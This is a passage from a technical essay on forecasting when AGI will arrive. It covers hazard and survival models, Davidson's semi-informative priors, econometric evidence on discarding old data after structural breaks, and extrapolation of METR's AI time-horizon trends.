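The survival function S(t) is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. In continuous time the hazard is a rate instead of a yearly probability. Over a short interval, the chance of arrival is the rate multiplied by the length of the interval, given no arrival before it. Adding up the rate from the start to time t gives the cumulative hazard H(t). *Reinforcement Learning with Non-Exponential Discounting* (2022) gives the standard relation between the two:

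S(t) = exp(−H(t)).

With a hazard of 1/300 a year for 70 years, H is 0.233 and S is 79%. If the technology hasn't arrived by then, the chance that it arrives in the next ten years is 1 − S(80)/S(70), or 3.3%. A constant hazard is the only memoryless kind, so a forecaster certain of the 1/300 would still give 3.3% after a thousand years of failure.

Many cases are right-censored, meaning that observation stops before arrival. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026), for example, treats a run as censored if it ends before the AI agent takes the action under study. A finished case contributes to the likelihood the probability of arriving exactly when it did, while a censored case contributes only S(t), the probability of arriving after t, the time observation stopped.

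Suppose three research fields reached their goals after 40, 60 and 100 years, and three others are still trying after 50, 70 and 80. If all six share one constant hazard, the best estimate is the number of arrivals divided by the total years of trying, which is 3/400, or 1/133 per year. Leaving out the unfinished fields would double the estimate to 1/67.

AGI is a single case, censored after 70 years if 2026 ends without it. Dividing arrivals by years at risk then gives a hazard of 0/70, or zero, so the forecaster needs a prior.

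### One hazard for each era

A piecewise-constant hazard stays the same within an era and jumps between eras. Suppose the hazard was λ for the 56 years from 1956 to 2012 and has been m times λ for the 14 years since. Then

S = exp(−(56 + 14m) × λ).

The forecaster does not know λ and gives it an exponential prior with mean 1/300, which has density 300 × exp(−300λ). Averaging S over this prior gives

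chance of no arrival so far = 300/(300 + 56 + 14m).

If the new hazard continues, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is

10m/(300 + 56 + 14m + 10m).

With m = 1, this is the continuous version of the semi-informative prior with one virtual success, and it gives the same 2.6% as before.

| Multiplier m | Chance of no arrival by the end of 2026 | Hazard now, per year | Chance of arrival in the next ten years |
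|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.27% | 2.6% |
| 3 | 75% | 0.75% | 7.0% |
| 10 | 60% | 2.0% | 16.8% |
| 30 | 39% | 3.9% | 27.9% |

The multiplier can raise the forecast much more than discarding old failures can, since discarding all 70 raises it only to 3.2%. But the multiplier can't be determined from the record. The lack of an arrival is only 1.3 times as probable with m = 1, meaning no rise in the hazard, as with m = 10. The best-fitting multiplier is zero, which would mean that AGI became impossible in 2012. If a forecaster starts with equal weights on the four rows, updating on the record leaves 32% on m = 1 and 15% on m = 30, and lowers the ten-year forecast from 13.6% to 11.1%.

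The date of the break matters less than the size of the jump. With m = 10, moving the break from 2012 to 2017 raises the forecast from 16.8% to 18.1%, and moving it to 2022 raises it to 19.8%. As m grows very large, the forecast approaches an upper limit of 10/24, or 42%, because only the 14 recent years count.

Even with many censored and finished cases, a change in the hazard is easy to misread. As with Lam's economic expansions, a mixture of cases with different constant hazards can look like a single hazard that falls over time. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) raises this problem for curves that show AI agents failing more often on longer tasks. Researchers can use repeated runs of the same task to separate a change in the risk of failure during a task from differences between tasks, which the curves alone can't do. Forecasters can't rerun the history of AI research to make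 the same distinction.

### Hazards that follow the number of researchers

The multiplier must therefore come from outside the record. Davidson took it from research inputs in the versions of his model that count researcher-years or computing power instead of calendar years.

For researchers he started from an economic model in which technology improves at the rate

dA/dt = δ × L × A^φ.

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers, δ is a constant, and φ describes how past progress affects the productivity of new research. If φ is below one, as twentieth-century data suggest, A is proportional to a power of the total researcher-years so far. He then assumed that each 1% improvement in A has the same unknown chance of producing AGI, so each 1% increase in total researcher-years also has a constant chance.

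To set that chance, he asked how fast a typical field grows. The effective number of researchers in the United States grew by 4.3% a year from 1930 to 2014, so he chose the first-trial probability that would reproduce his calendar-year forecasts at that rate. The number of AI papers had grown by about 11% a year for two decades. At 11%, each year of AI research contains as many trials as about 2.5 typical years (ln 1.11 divided by ln 1.043). The 64 years to 2020 then count as 159, and the 16 years to 2036 count as 40. With a calendar-year first-trial probability of 1/300, the chance of AGI by 2036 is

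40/(300 + 159 + 40) = 8%,

compared with 4.2% in calendar years. If typical growth is 8.6% instead, the forecast is 5.1%. His sources put the growth of AI research anywhere between 3% and 21% a year, which gives forecasts from 3.2% to 11%.

The 2.5 multiplier applies to the whole record, so it adds past failures as well as future chances. It gives a ten-year forecast of 5.0% at the end of 2026. If the hazard had not risen 2.5-fold until 2012, the forecast would be 6.0%.

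Under a different definition, every researcher-year has the same chance of success, so the hazard grows in proportion to the number of researchers. Suppose researchers increase by 11% a year and AGI has a 25% chance of arriving in the first century. The chance for the ten years to 2036 is 2.6%, the same as in the calendar-year model, but it rises to 6.8% for the following decade and 16% for the one after. Davidson rejected this definition because it concentrates the probability in a few decades, and because even after a thousand years of failure it would leave the next year's chance as high as ever. The definition would also require φ to equal exactly one in the economic model, and he found no evidence for that.

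### Hazards that follow computing power

In the compute version, a trial is a 1% increase in the largest amount of computation used to develop an AI system. Davidson set the chance per trial in four ways, and his central forecast of 15% averages them:

- **Exchange rate with research.** He assumed that one doubling of researcher-years is worth about five doublings of computation. This came from an OpenAI finding that better algorithms had cut the computation needed for a standard image-recognition test 44-fold in seven years, or about 5.5 doublings. In the same period, researcher-years had doubled about once.
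- **A human lifetime.** AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by the time a training run uses 10^24 operations, his estimate for a brain's activity over 30 years.
- **Evolution.** AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 10^41 operations, an estimate for all the nervous systems in evolutionary history, and no chance before 10^21.
- **Even spread.** Each tenfold increase between 10^21 and 10^41 operations is equally likely to be the one that produces AGI, with a 20% chance that AGI needs more.

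He added the even spread because his usual prior handles an upper limit badly. If a forecaster thinks AGI needs at least 10^20 operations and is 90% sure it needs no more than 10^40, the usual prior gives a better than even chance of AGI by 10^23. The prior's long tail forces most of the remaining probability close to the lower limit.

Each method also needs a forecast of the largest training run in 2036. He considered runs costing $100 million and $100 billion, and assumed that the price of computation would fall a hundredfold from its 2020 level.

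Those assumptions need updating. Suppose the largest run by the end of 2026 used 10^27 operations, a round figure chosen for illustration. That is about 3,300 times as many as the language model GPT-3 used when it set the record in 2020, and already more than the roughly 7 × 10^26 that his $100 million would buy in 2036. The last three columns give the chance of AGI between the end of 2026 and the end of 2036, for different increases in the largest run over those ten years.

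| Method | 2020 forecast for 2036, $100 million to $100 billion | Tenfold increase | Thousandfold increase | 100,000-fold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange rate with research | 7–13% | 2% | 6% | 9% |
| Human lifetime | 9–16% | 3% | 7% | 11% |
| Evolution | 13–22% | 4% | 10% | 16% |
| Even spread | 15–29% | 5% | 16% | 26% |
| Average | 11–20% | 3% | 10% | 16% |

The probability depends mainly on how many more times the largest run can grow tenfold, and hardly at all on the size already reached. Starting from 10^26 operations instead would change the figures in the thousandfold column by at most one percentage point. Cost limits further growth. At the prices Davidson projected for 2036, a run a thousand times larger would cost about $150 billion, and one 100,000 times larger about $15 trillion. A forecaster who accepts his framework and those prices therefore has trouble getting much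 above 10%. That is lower than Davidson's 15% for the same date, partly because six of the sixteen years have passed.

The researcher version gives similar figures. If AI research kept growing by 11% a year, the ten-year forecast is 5.0%, as above. If growth jumped to 21% after 2020 and stays there, the forecast is 7.8%. The effect is delayed because total researcher-years grow more slowly than the number of researchers until the larger workforce has been at work for some time.

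These versions also imply a smaller jump in the hazard than the recent growth in spending might suggest. Under the exchange rate, a tenfold increase in computation counts as about 11 typical years of research. From 1956 to 2020, falling prices and rising budgets together added about three typical years per calendar year. A tenfold increase every two years adds 5.5 per calendar year, so even at that pace the hazard is less than twice its 1956–2020 average. A forecaster who uses m = 10 has to believe that progress now brings AGI closer by much more than the growth in inputs implies.

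### Hazards that rise and then fall

A hazard can also rise because AGI needs several independent achievements, as in the conjunctive model from the first section. With one virtual success, the chance that one achievement is complete within t years is t/(N − 1 + t). The chance that all k are complete is

[t/(N − 1 + t)]^k.

Davidson chose N so that AGI had about a 25% chance in its first century. This gives N = 300 for a single achievement, 100 for two and 17 for ten. The table shows the resulting hazard for the next year, given that AGI has not yet arrived.

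| Years of research so far | One achievement | Two achievements | Ten achievements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33% | 0.01% | almost none |
| 10 | 0.32% | 0.16% | under 0.01% |
| 30 | 0.30% | 0.29% | 0.17% |
| 70 | 0.27% | 0.35% | 0.39% |
| 100 | 0.25% | 0.34% | 0.40% |
| 200 | 0.20% | 0.27% | 0.32% |

The hazard is low early on because several achievements must all be completed. It rises as it becomes more likely that only one remains, then falls as continued failure suggests that the remaining one is very hard. The model has no break, yet with ten achievements the hazard after 70 years is more than sixty times its level after 10 years.

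Most of that rise came long before the recent fast years. With ten achievements, the hazard in 2026 is only about a tenth higher than in 2012 (m = 1.1). The chance of AGI in the ten years to 2036 is 2.6% with one achievement, 3.4% with two and 3.9% with ten.

In the sequential model, the achievements must happen in a fixed order, with at most one per trial. The formula above no longer applies, so Davidson simulated the model. The hazard stayed low for longer and then rose further. With ten steps, it overtook the one-achievement hazard after about 50 years.

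The results depend on which long-run belief the forecaster holds fixed. A forecaster who requires a hundred achievements, and matches the model to the chance of AGI that a first-trial probability of 1/1000 implies over five centuries instead of one, will find almost no chance of AGI in the first hundred years. Davidson thought it unreasonable to be confident of this view, but gave it some weight by raising the probability that AGI is impossible.

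### Published models of arrival

Other authors have used hazard models for AI's arrival, though mostly as an input to something else.

*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) assumes a constant hazard of 1.6% a year for transformative AGI, which means a 27.5% chance by 2043. The figure comes from a panel at Open Philanthropy whose members put the chance of AGI by that year at anywhere from about 10% to 45%. Constant hazards of 0.5% to 2.9% a year over twenty years would give those probabilities. The 1.6% lies between the rows for m = 3 and m = 10 in the piecewise example, but it isn't independent support for a multiplier because the panel's opinions already took recent progress into account.

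In a 2013 proposal that Davidson discusses, Fallenstein put a Pareto distribution (a power law) on the total time until AGI. Its hazard after t years is α/t, where α is a constant, so it falls over time. If α = 1 and 70 years have passed without AGI, the chance of arrival in the next ten years is 10/80, or 12.5%, and the chance that AGI takes at least another 70 years is 50%. The chance that the wait doubles is the same whether research has lasted one year or fifty. Davidson objected that this makes the early years look too promising, a fault he also found in Laplace's rule. His own distribution behaves like a Pareto distribution only after a very long run of failures.

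*Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models how people save when they expect AI to replace human labour. To get arrival dates, it assumes that transformative AI requires an uncertain number of breakthroughs and that each month is a trial that may produce one. The chance of success has a beta distribution, as in the semi-informative prior. Maresca cuts off the distribution of arrival dates at 60 years and assigns the remaining probability to transformative AI never arriving.

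The structure resembles Davidson's sequential model, but in the usual form of this distribution all the breakthroughs share one unknown chance of success, so quick early breakthroughs would make the later ones look easier. Davidson's steps are independent, so completing one gives no information about the next. A version in which people learn from each breakthrough could use progress as evidence, but Maresca left it as a possible extension, and people in the model learn only that another year has passed. Maresca chose the parameters to match forecasts by Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy, and by users of the forecasting site Metaculus, so the curve is a smooth version of their opinions.

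*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) models a later stage, with a hazard that depends on AI progress itself. It treats an intelligence explosion, in which AI progress feeds on itself and accelerates without limit, as the result of ideas that come at random times. In its main example, with an initial doubling time of 4.5 months, the explosion would take 16.65 months without randomness. The actual time stays close to that figure if there are many small ideas, but varies widely if there are a few large ones, in which case the chance of an explosion within a year is 14–20%. The paper presents these numbers as illustrations, and the chance within a year depends on the choice of calibration. The numbers assume that rapid self-reinforcing progress has already begun, so they can't be used to forecast when it will begin.

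The well-known forum essay *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1% likely* multiplies conditional probabilities for ten necessary events instead of using a survival model. These include a 60% chance that people invent the required algorithms and a 40% chance that AGI can learn faster than humans. The product is 0.4% by 2043. Over twenty years, that implies a hazard of about 1 in 5,000 a year, below the 1 in 3,000 that Davidson considered the lowest defensible first-trial probability. The essay sets a demanding target, AGI that can do most human work for less than $25 an hour.

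A reader asked what the 60% factor covers, because the essay justified it with evidence about how complicated projects fail in practice and then counted more ways to fail in the other factors. If the same failure is counted in two factors, their product is too low. The conjunctive model avoids this double counting by giving each achievement the same kind of prior and updating only on the fact that at least one is still incomplete.

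### Visible closeness to the goal

A hazard model can leave out obvious evidence about how close AGI is, and survival analysis shows why. *Modifying Survival Models To Accommodate Thresholding Behavior* (2022) points out that a survival model can also describe a stimulus that triggers an event when the cumulative hazard reaches an unknown threshold, which has an exponential distribution with mean one. That distribution is memoryless, so the expected remaining distance to the threshold is the same however much hazard has built up, and progress in such a model gives no indication that the event is near.

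For some goals this is plainly wrong. Davidson's example is a large civilisation on Mars, which would give clear signs long before it existed. He suggested using the prior to forecast when the signs will appear, instead of when the event will happen. In the piecewise example, the forecast depends heavily on reading the signs correctly. Suppose m = 10 and unmistakable signs would come at least three years before AGI. If there are none yet, AGI can't arrive before 2030, and the chance by the end of 2036 falls from 16.8% to 11.7%. If the signs have appeared and the hazard is now one in three a year, the chance is 96%. A forecaster who gives a 20% probability to the signs having appeared ends at 29%, and two thirds of that comes from the possibility that they have.

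This objection led Davidson to lower his near-term forecast in 2021, but it can also raise a forecast today. He said the size of the correction should depend on how far AI systems are from AGI, how fast and how steadily they are closing the gap, and how sure the forecaster is of all three. These are judgments about progress indicators, and a forecaster who can make them well has less need of a hazard rate. Models that set a required amount of computation and date AGI to when developers reach it rely entirely on such judgments. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) traces the history of this method back to the 1980s.

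Davidson has used both a hazard model and a model that starts from an estimated computing requirement. His hazard model gave an 8% chance of AGI by 2036 and only a 20% chance by 2100, while his 2023 compute-based model gave a median of 2043 for transformative AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, lists both the 8% estimate and the 2043 median.

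Inputs are already some evidence of how close a technology is. Davidson noted that companies will pay for a $100 billion training run only if earlier systems look promising, and researchers join a field partly because it is succeeding. He considered it a drawback that fast growth in the field doesn't count as a sign of progress under any of his researcher-based definitions. A forecaster can correct for this by raising the multiplier when inputs surge, but raising it again because recent systems are impressive would count much of the same evidence twice.

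## Whether dropping old data improves forecasts

If the rate of progress has changed, old data bias an estimate of the current rate. Dropping them removes the bias but makes the estimate noisier, because only a few recent years remain. Most of the evidence on this tradeoff comes from economists, because they face it whenever they forecast inflation or interest rates and can check their forecasts a month or a quarter later.

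### A rate that shifts once

Suppose the yearly gains in a series scatter around an underlying rate with standard deviation σ, and the rate shifted by d at a known date. The forecaster has a years of data from before the shift and b years from after it. The average of the new years is unbiased, with an expected squared error of σ²/b. The average of all the years scatters less, but the old years pull it away from the current rate. Its expected squared error is

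[d × a/(a + b)]² + σ²/(a + b).

Pooling all the years beats using the new ones alone when this is below σ²/b, which simplifies to

d² < σ² × (1/a + 1/b).

The right-hand side is the squared standard error of the difference between the old and new averages, so keeping the old years helps if the true shift is smaller than that standard error.

In the invented series, with sixty slow years, four fast ones and a yearly scatter of five points, that standard error is 2.6 points. The rate rose by nine points, from one point a year to ten, which is far more than the standard error, so pooling the slow and fast years makes the forecast worse. If the rate had risen by only two points, from one to three, pooling would improve it.

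A forecaster can also give old years a reduced weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich (2013), in *Optimal Forecasts in the Presence of Structural Breaks*, derive the weights that minimise the expected squared error. After a single shift, every new year gets the same weight, and each old year gets a fraction of it:

1/(1 + a × d²/σ²).

This discount exponent, calculated from the size of the shift, gives the same estimate as a commensurate prior with an expected shift of d. However long the old record is, it counts for at most σ²/d² years of new data. That is about a third of a year for the nine-point shift and about six years for the two-point shift.

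The table gives the typical error in the estimated rate, in points a year, as a root mean squared error.

| Method | Rate rises from 1 to 3 | Rate rises from 1 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All 64 years, equally weighted | 2.0 | 8.5 |
| Four new years only | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Best single window, size of shift known | 1.95 | 2.5 |
| Best weights, size of shift known | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Best weights, size of shift estimated from the data | 2.1 | 2.7 |

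A window is a run of the most recent years, all weighted equally. The best window includes 14 slow years and the four new ones after the small shift, but only the four new ones after the large shift. In the last row, the forecaster doesn't know the size of the shift and estimates it from the observed difference between the two averages. That difference is so noisy that the weights calculated from it do worse than simple pooling in the left column and worse than dropping the old years in the right column. So the slow decades barely help a forecaster who is sure that AI sped up tenfold, and trying to use them can make the forecast worse if the speed-up has to be estimated.

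### Tests on simulated breaks

*Selection of Estimation Window in the Presence of Breaks* (Pesaran and Timmermann, 2006) showed that the same trade-off holds in regression models. Old data are more useful when the break is small, when few observations follow it, and when the noise has increased since. Pesaran and Timmermann then compared several ways of choosing a window on 5,000 simulated series for each kind of break. The next table covers series of 100 observations with a break after the 75th. The small break raises the effect of a predictor by half, and the large one doubles it. In the last column, only the noise changes, and its standard deviation quadruples. Each figure is the mean squared error of the next forecast, divided by the mean squared error from using all the data.

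| Method | No break | Small break | Large break | Only the noise changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimate the break date and use only later data | 1.02 | 0.86 | 0.40 | 1.21 |
| Estimate the break and calculate the best window | 1.02 | 0.88 | 0.43 | 1.19 |
| Pick the start date that best forecast the last 25 observations | 1.03 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 1.03 |
| Average the forecasts from all start dates | 1.03 | 0.79 | 0.56 | 1.04 |

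Calculating the best window did slightly worse than dropping the old data because, as in the earlier example, the forecaster has to estimate the shift. The date of the shift was also difficult to estimate. Even for large breaks after observation 75, the average estimated date was observation 62, so the method meant to drop all the old data kept about a dozen old observations.

The third method did poorly after the large break because it needs the last 25 observations for checking and at least ten more for fitting, so every window it considers starts before the break. A forecaster with four years of data on fast progress has too little to set any aside for such a check.

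Dropping old data can do more harm when there are few recent observations. In these simulations, it raised forecast error by 2% when there was no break and reduced it by 60% when there was a large one, but the forecasters had 25 new observations. If the invented series had never changed pace, using only its last four years would raise the squared error of a one-year forecast by 23% and make the error in the estimated rate four times as large.

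### Averaging across windows

Averaging forecasts from many windows is the usual compromise, because it doesn't require a break date. It did best of the four methods after the small break, but after a large, recent break it keeps too much old data. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich calculated its expected squared error for a series of 100 observations with a break before the last five. If the shift was half the size of the scatter, averaging cut the error by 3% compared with using all the data, about the same as keeping only the five new observations. If the shift was twice the size of the scatter, averaging cut the error by 17%, and keeping only the new observations cut it by 74%.

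In the invented series, averaging over every window from the last four years to all 64 gives the four fast years only 19% of the weight. The estimated rate is 2.7 points a year, which puts the goal 37 years away, compared with ten years at the recent rate. The typical error in the rate is 7.3 points. After the two-point shift, the same average has a typical error of 1.8 points, a smaller error than using all the years or only the new ones.

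A related method averages the best weights for each possible break date, treating all dates as equally likely, which gives weights that rise smoothly towards the present. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich average over dates because they found that an error in the date usually matters more than an error in the size of the shift. They tested the method on GDP forecasts for nine industrial economies from 1994 to 2009, using the gap between long-term and short-term interest rates as the predictor. Forecasts that relied on estimated break dates did poorly. The averaged weights gave the largest improvement over equal weights, and the improvement was statistically significant.

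Applied to the invented series, these weights give the last four years 23% of the total and lead to a forecast that the goal is 33 years away. Recent years get so little weight because the method doesn't use the data to estimate when the change happened. The change-point model described earlier does, and it gave a 53% chance of reaching the goal within 13 years.

With more than one break, it isn't always best to give the newest observations the most weight. Pesaran, Pick and Pranovich give an example with eras of 30, 30 and 40 observations, in which the oldest era's rate is slightly below the present rate and the middle era's is well above it. Each observation from the oldest era gets a weight of 1.4%, compared with 1.1% for one from the present era and 0.5% for one from the middle era, because the oldest era's bias offsets the middle era's. This could matter for AI only if progress was faster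 in some earlier era than it is now. If each era is faster than the last, the biases all have the same sign and can't offset one another.

### Tests on economic series

The number of breaks is known in a simulation but has to be estimated in real data. Koop and Potter (2007), in *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks*, fitted a model with an unknown number of breaks to US inflation and GDP growth. They found more breaks than earlier researchers had, so many that the model resembled one whose parameters drift continuously. But the count depends on the priors. Using a simplified version of the model, Bauwens and colleagues found either one break in GDP growth, in 1983, or none, depending on how many past quarters the equation included.

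The same study compared break models with simpler methods on its 60 US series, 39 quarterly and 21 monthly, which run from 1959 to 2011. Bauwens and colleagues fitted each model to the data up to 1979 and forecast one period and one year ahead. They then added one observation at a time, refitting and forecasting again until the end of the record. Ten models allowed breaks or drifting parameters. The rest, seven for quarterly data and nine for monthly, did not model breaks, but most used a rolling window of recent years, which also drops old data.

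The forecasts were scored by the size of their errors and by the probability each model gave to the actual outcome. The second score also depends on whether the forecast range was too wide or too narrow. The table gives the share of series in which the best model allowed breaks.

| Series and horizon | Smallest error | Highest probability for the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Quarterly, one quarter ahead | 85% | about 20% |
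| Quarterly, one year ahead | 80% | about 20% |
| Monthly, one month ahead | 67% | 5% |
| Monthly, one year ahead | 67% | 0% |

When a break model had the smallest error, the margin was usually narrow. In the quarterly data, the best break model's error was on average 1.3% smaller than the best other model's one quarter ahead and 1.9% smaller a year ahead, and neither difference was statistically significant. Break models also outnumbered the others, so one would be expected to come first in 59% of series even if all seventeen quarterly models were equally good. The break models' largest gains were a year ahead, with errors 11% smaller for corporate bond yields and 8% smaller for the GDP price index. Their worst loss was on export growth one quarter ahead, where a ten-year rolling window beat them by about 5%.

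On the other score, the models without explicit breaks had a larger lead, which grew with the horizon. For quarterly series, it averaged 3.5% one quarter ahead and 6.5% a year ahead. For monthly series, it averaged 5.9% at the shorter horizon and 16.3% at the longer one. None of these averages was statistically significant either.

A rolling window had the smallest error in only one quarterly series at each horizon, while the equations fitted to all the data had the smallest error in three series one quarter ahead and four a year ahead. But rolling windows gave the outcome the highest probability in 21 of the 39 series one quarter ahead and 14 a year ahead. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that the width of the forecast ranges explains at least part of the difference. The noise in many of these series fell sharply in the early 1980s, and a window of recent years adjusts quickly to the new level.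 For these series, dropping old data improved the stated uncertainty more than it improved the central forecast.

A statistically detectable break may also be too small to be worth modelling. If the break date is known, an ordinary test detects a shift when the observed difference between the averages exceeds about two standard errors. But modelling the break improves on pooling only if the true shift exceeds one standard error, and testing for that at the same significance level requires an observed difference of about 2.65 standard errors. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, developed a test of whether modelling a break improves forecasts that also works when the date is uncertain. Across a large number of economic series, they found that breaks relevant to forecasting were much rarer than standard tests suggest. In the invented series,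 the observed difference is 3.5 standard errors, so it would pass the 2.65 threshold if the forecaster had fixed the break date beforehand.

### Applying the results to an arrival

The comparison between the shift and its standard error applies to any progress indicator, but it matters more at long horizons than these tests suggest. An error in the estimated rate adds up each year, while independent yearly noise partly cancels. After the two-point shift, using the best weights instead of only the four new years cuts the typical forecast error by 6% at one year and 24% at ten years. The calculation assumes that the rate doesn't change again, a much safer assumption over a quarter than over a decade. The Treasury bill test used a five-year horizon, but only one starting point.

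Economic tests also had far more data. Bauwens and colleagues had 83 quarterly observations before their first forecast and then scored more than 120 forecasts for each series. The shortest new era in Pesaran and Timmermann's simulations had 25 observations, compared with four in the invented series. Measuring AI progress every month would not make up the difference if the yearly scatter consists of lasting shocks, as in the random-walk model of technology costs. The uncertainty in the average rate would then depend on how many years the record covers, so 48 monthly changes would estimate it no more precisely than four yearly ones, though they would help to date the break.

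Years without arrival can't be used to compare methods in this way. If forecasters published a probability of AGI each year and scored it at the end of the year, a forecast of zero would score best until AGI arrived, because each year without AGI favours the lower forecast. The scores would also separate forecasters slowly. Fourteen years without AGI favour a constant annual forecast of 1/300 over one of 1/30 by a factor of only 1.5. Scoring forecasts across many technologies would avoid these problems, provided the collection includes technologies that never arrived.

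## From a fitted rate of progress to an arrival date

A forecaster who has decided how much weight to give old data can turn a progress indicator into a date by fitting a rate to the series, setting a level that will count as arrival, and calculating when the series reaches it. The forecast for the invented series used this method, with a hundred points to go. Among real indicators, forecasters most often use the time horizon measured by METR, a research non-profit in Berkeley.

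METR defines the length of a software task as the time a skilled human needs to finish it. AI systems attempt each of METR's tasks several times, and for each system METR fits a curve that relates the chance of success to task length. The system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. It measures how hard a task the system can do, not how long the system can run unattended.

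Horizons have grown roughly exponentially, so the natural rate is a doubling time, D. If the current horizon is h and the threshold is H, then

time to the threshold = D × log₂(H/h).

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, has a horizon of about 12 hours. A working month is 167 hours, or 13.9 times as long, so a month-long horizon is 3.8 doublings away. METR (2026) gives three doubling times: 89 days for models released since 2024, 131 for those since 2023, and 196 for those since 2019. At these rates, reaching a month-long horizon would take about 340, 500 or 750 days. The table gives the dates for this threshold and three others, counting from February 2026.

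| Threshold | Doublings needed | At 89 days (since 2024) | At 131 days (since 2023) | At 196 days (since 2019) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Working week, 40 hours | 1.7 | July 2026 | September 2026 | January 2027 |
| Working month, 167 hours | 3.8 | January 2027 | June 2027 | February 2028 |
| Working year, 2,000 hours | 7.4 | November 2027 | September 2028 | January 2030 |
| Ten working years, 20,000 hours | 10.7 | September 2028 | December 2029 | November 2031 |

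### The window is a choice of regime

Fitting only the models since 2024 amounts to choosing a late regime start-time, but without the ceiling that limited the effect of a late start-time on years without AGI. The shortest window gives a rate of progress 2.2 times that of the longest at every threshold.

If a forecaster can't choose a window and averages the three instead, the arrival date depends on whether they average doubling times or rates. The mean of the three doubling times is 139 days, which puts the month-long horizon in July 2027. The mean of the three rates, in doublings per year, corresponds to a doubling time of 125 days, which puts it in May 2027.

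Partial pooling is a more principled compromise between the historical and recent rates. *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (Greenblatt, 2025) puts the historical doubling time at around 210 days, or 1.7 doublings a year. A line through the five record-setting models since 2024 in METR's January tables gives 4.05 doublings a year, with a standard error of about 0.4. If the forecaster expects rates to shift by about one doubling a year between eras, these five models dominate the pooled estimate, which is 3.7 doublings a year and puts the month-long horizon 375 days away. If the expected shift is only 0.4, the recent models no longer dominate, and the estimate falls to 2.8, which puts the horizon about 490 days away.

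The arrival date also depends on where the extrapolation starts, which is easy to overlook. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.6, whereas *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) extends the fitted line. Its fit since 2023 has a doubling time of 129 days and reaches 167 hours around September 2027, with a range of April 2027 to February 2028 when the models are resampled. Its fit since 2019 gets there in November 2028. These dates are about three and nine months later than the table's, because Opus 4.6 lies above both lines, and well above the line since 2019. The table therefore assumes that the newest model's lead over the trend is permanent, where extending the line would treat it as luck.

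### Whether the series has a break

The gap between 89 and 196 days suggests that the rate changed. METR's January tables allow a small test of this. They give horizons on the current task suite for seven models that set a record when they came out: two versions of GPT-4 (3.5 and 3.6 minutes), GPT-4o (5), Claude 3.7 Sonnet (60), o3 (121), GPT-5 (214) and Claude Opus 4.5 (320). The next table shows several curves fitted by least squares to the base-2 logarithms of these horizons.

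| Fit | Sum of squared errors | Doubling time in November 2025 | Reaches 167 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| One straight line | 4.6 | 131 days | September 2027 |
| A steadily steepening curve (quadratic) | 2.0 | 69 days | August 2026 |
| Two slopes | 0.7 | 90 days | January 2027 |
| Two slopes, without GPT-4o | 0.2 | 112 days | May 2027 |

Two slopes have a clearly better BIC than one line, with the bend in March 2024. But the two-slope fit has four parameters and only seven points, and BIC is an approximation for large samples. Leaving out GPT-4o alone moves the bend to somewhere between March and November 2023 and moves the forecast four months later.

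METR's longer series, which includes the models these seven skip, has the same weakness. Refitting it thousands of times with a fifth of the models left out gives dates for the bend from the start of 2023 to May 2024, with a median in April 2024. The obvious explanation for the bend is the arrival of reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering. These dates make that explanation harder to support, because OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. A Bayesian version of the comparison gives two slopes 64% of the weight, which is mild support.

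The shape of the curve is harder to determine than whether it bends. In a Bayesian model that lets tasks of equal length differ in difficulty, a straight line, a quadratic, a power law and a curve that levels off all fit METR's newer data almost equally well. The first three eventually cross any threshold, while the last almost never reaches tasks that take a working month. Since the data don't distinguish between these outcomes, the forecast depends on the forecaster's prior.

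### Eight curves on four metrics

The most thorough test so far is Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026). It fits eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola that goes to infinity at a finite date, and scores them by hindcasting, as Nagy and colleagues did for technology costs. Epoch AI chose its main score, the average error of forecasts up to six months ahead, before comparing the curves.

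Three of the four metrics Epoch AI used sped up relative to a single line from 2023 onward: its own capabilities index, the logarithm of METR's 50% horizon, and an index built from several mathematics benchmarks. On these three, two separate lines did best, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

The fourth metric comes from WeirdML, a benchmark that gives a model five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. A single line fitted it best. The speed-up may be confined to the kinds of task that developers train on most, where a computer can check the answer. Or the analysis may have missed a break, since WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which limits the power to detect one.

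Splitting the data by type of model instead of by date changes the forecast, because it separates a jump from a change of slope. Suppose a horizon rose by six doublings in 540 days, and one of those doublings came from the switch to reasoning, which won't happen again. A line fitted through the whole rise has a doubling time of 90 days. Without that doubling, the lasting rate is five doublings in 540 days, or one every 108 days, and at that rate reaching a month-long horizon takes about 410 days instead of 340.

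Epoch AI acknowledges that several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each metric, so it can't determine a growth rate. The reasoning label is also ambiguous, because developers scaled up reinforcement learning and used more computation on each answer within the same few months.

### The sigmoid alternative

*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially*, the paper that predicts a slowdown from S-curves, also fits one S-curve to METR's data without splitting capability into parts. The curve's turning point is 6 June 2025. Its squared error on the horizon in minutes is 27, against 340 for METR's exponential. This measure favors the S-curve because errors in minutes come mostly from the longest horizons, while METR fits the logarithm of the horizon, which treats a miss by a factor of two the same at three minutes as at three hours.

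A curve of this type levels off at twice its height at the turning point. On the tasks the paper used, o3 had a horizon of 94 minutes in April 2025 and GPT-5 had 138 minutes in August. Doubling those figures gives a ceiling of roughly three to four and a half hours. The paper's data stop at a model released on 19 November 2025. Claude Opus 4.5, released within days of that, exceeded the single S-curve's ceiling with a horizon of 289 minutes on the same tasks, and Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours.

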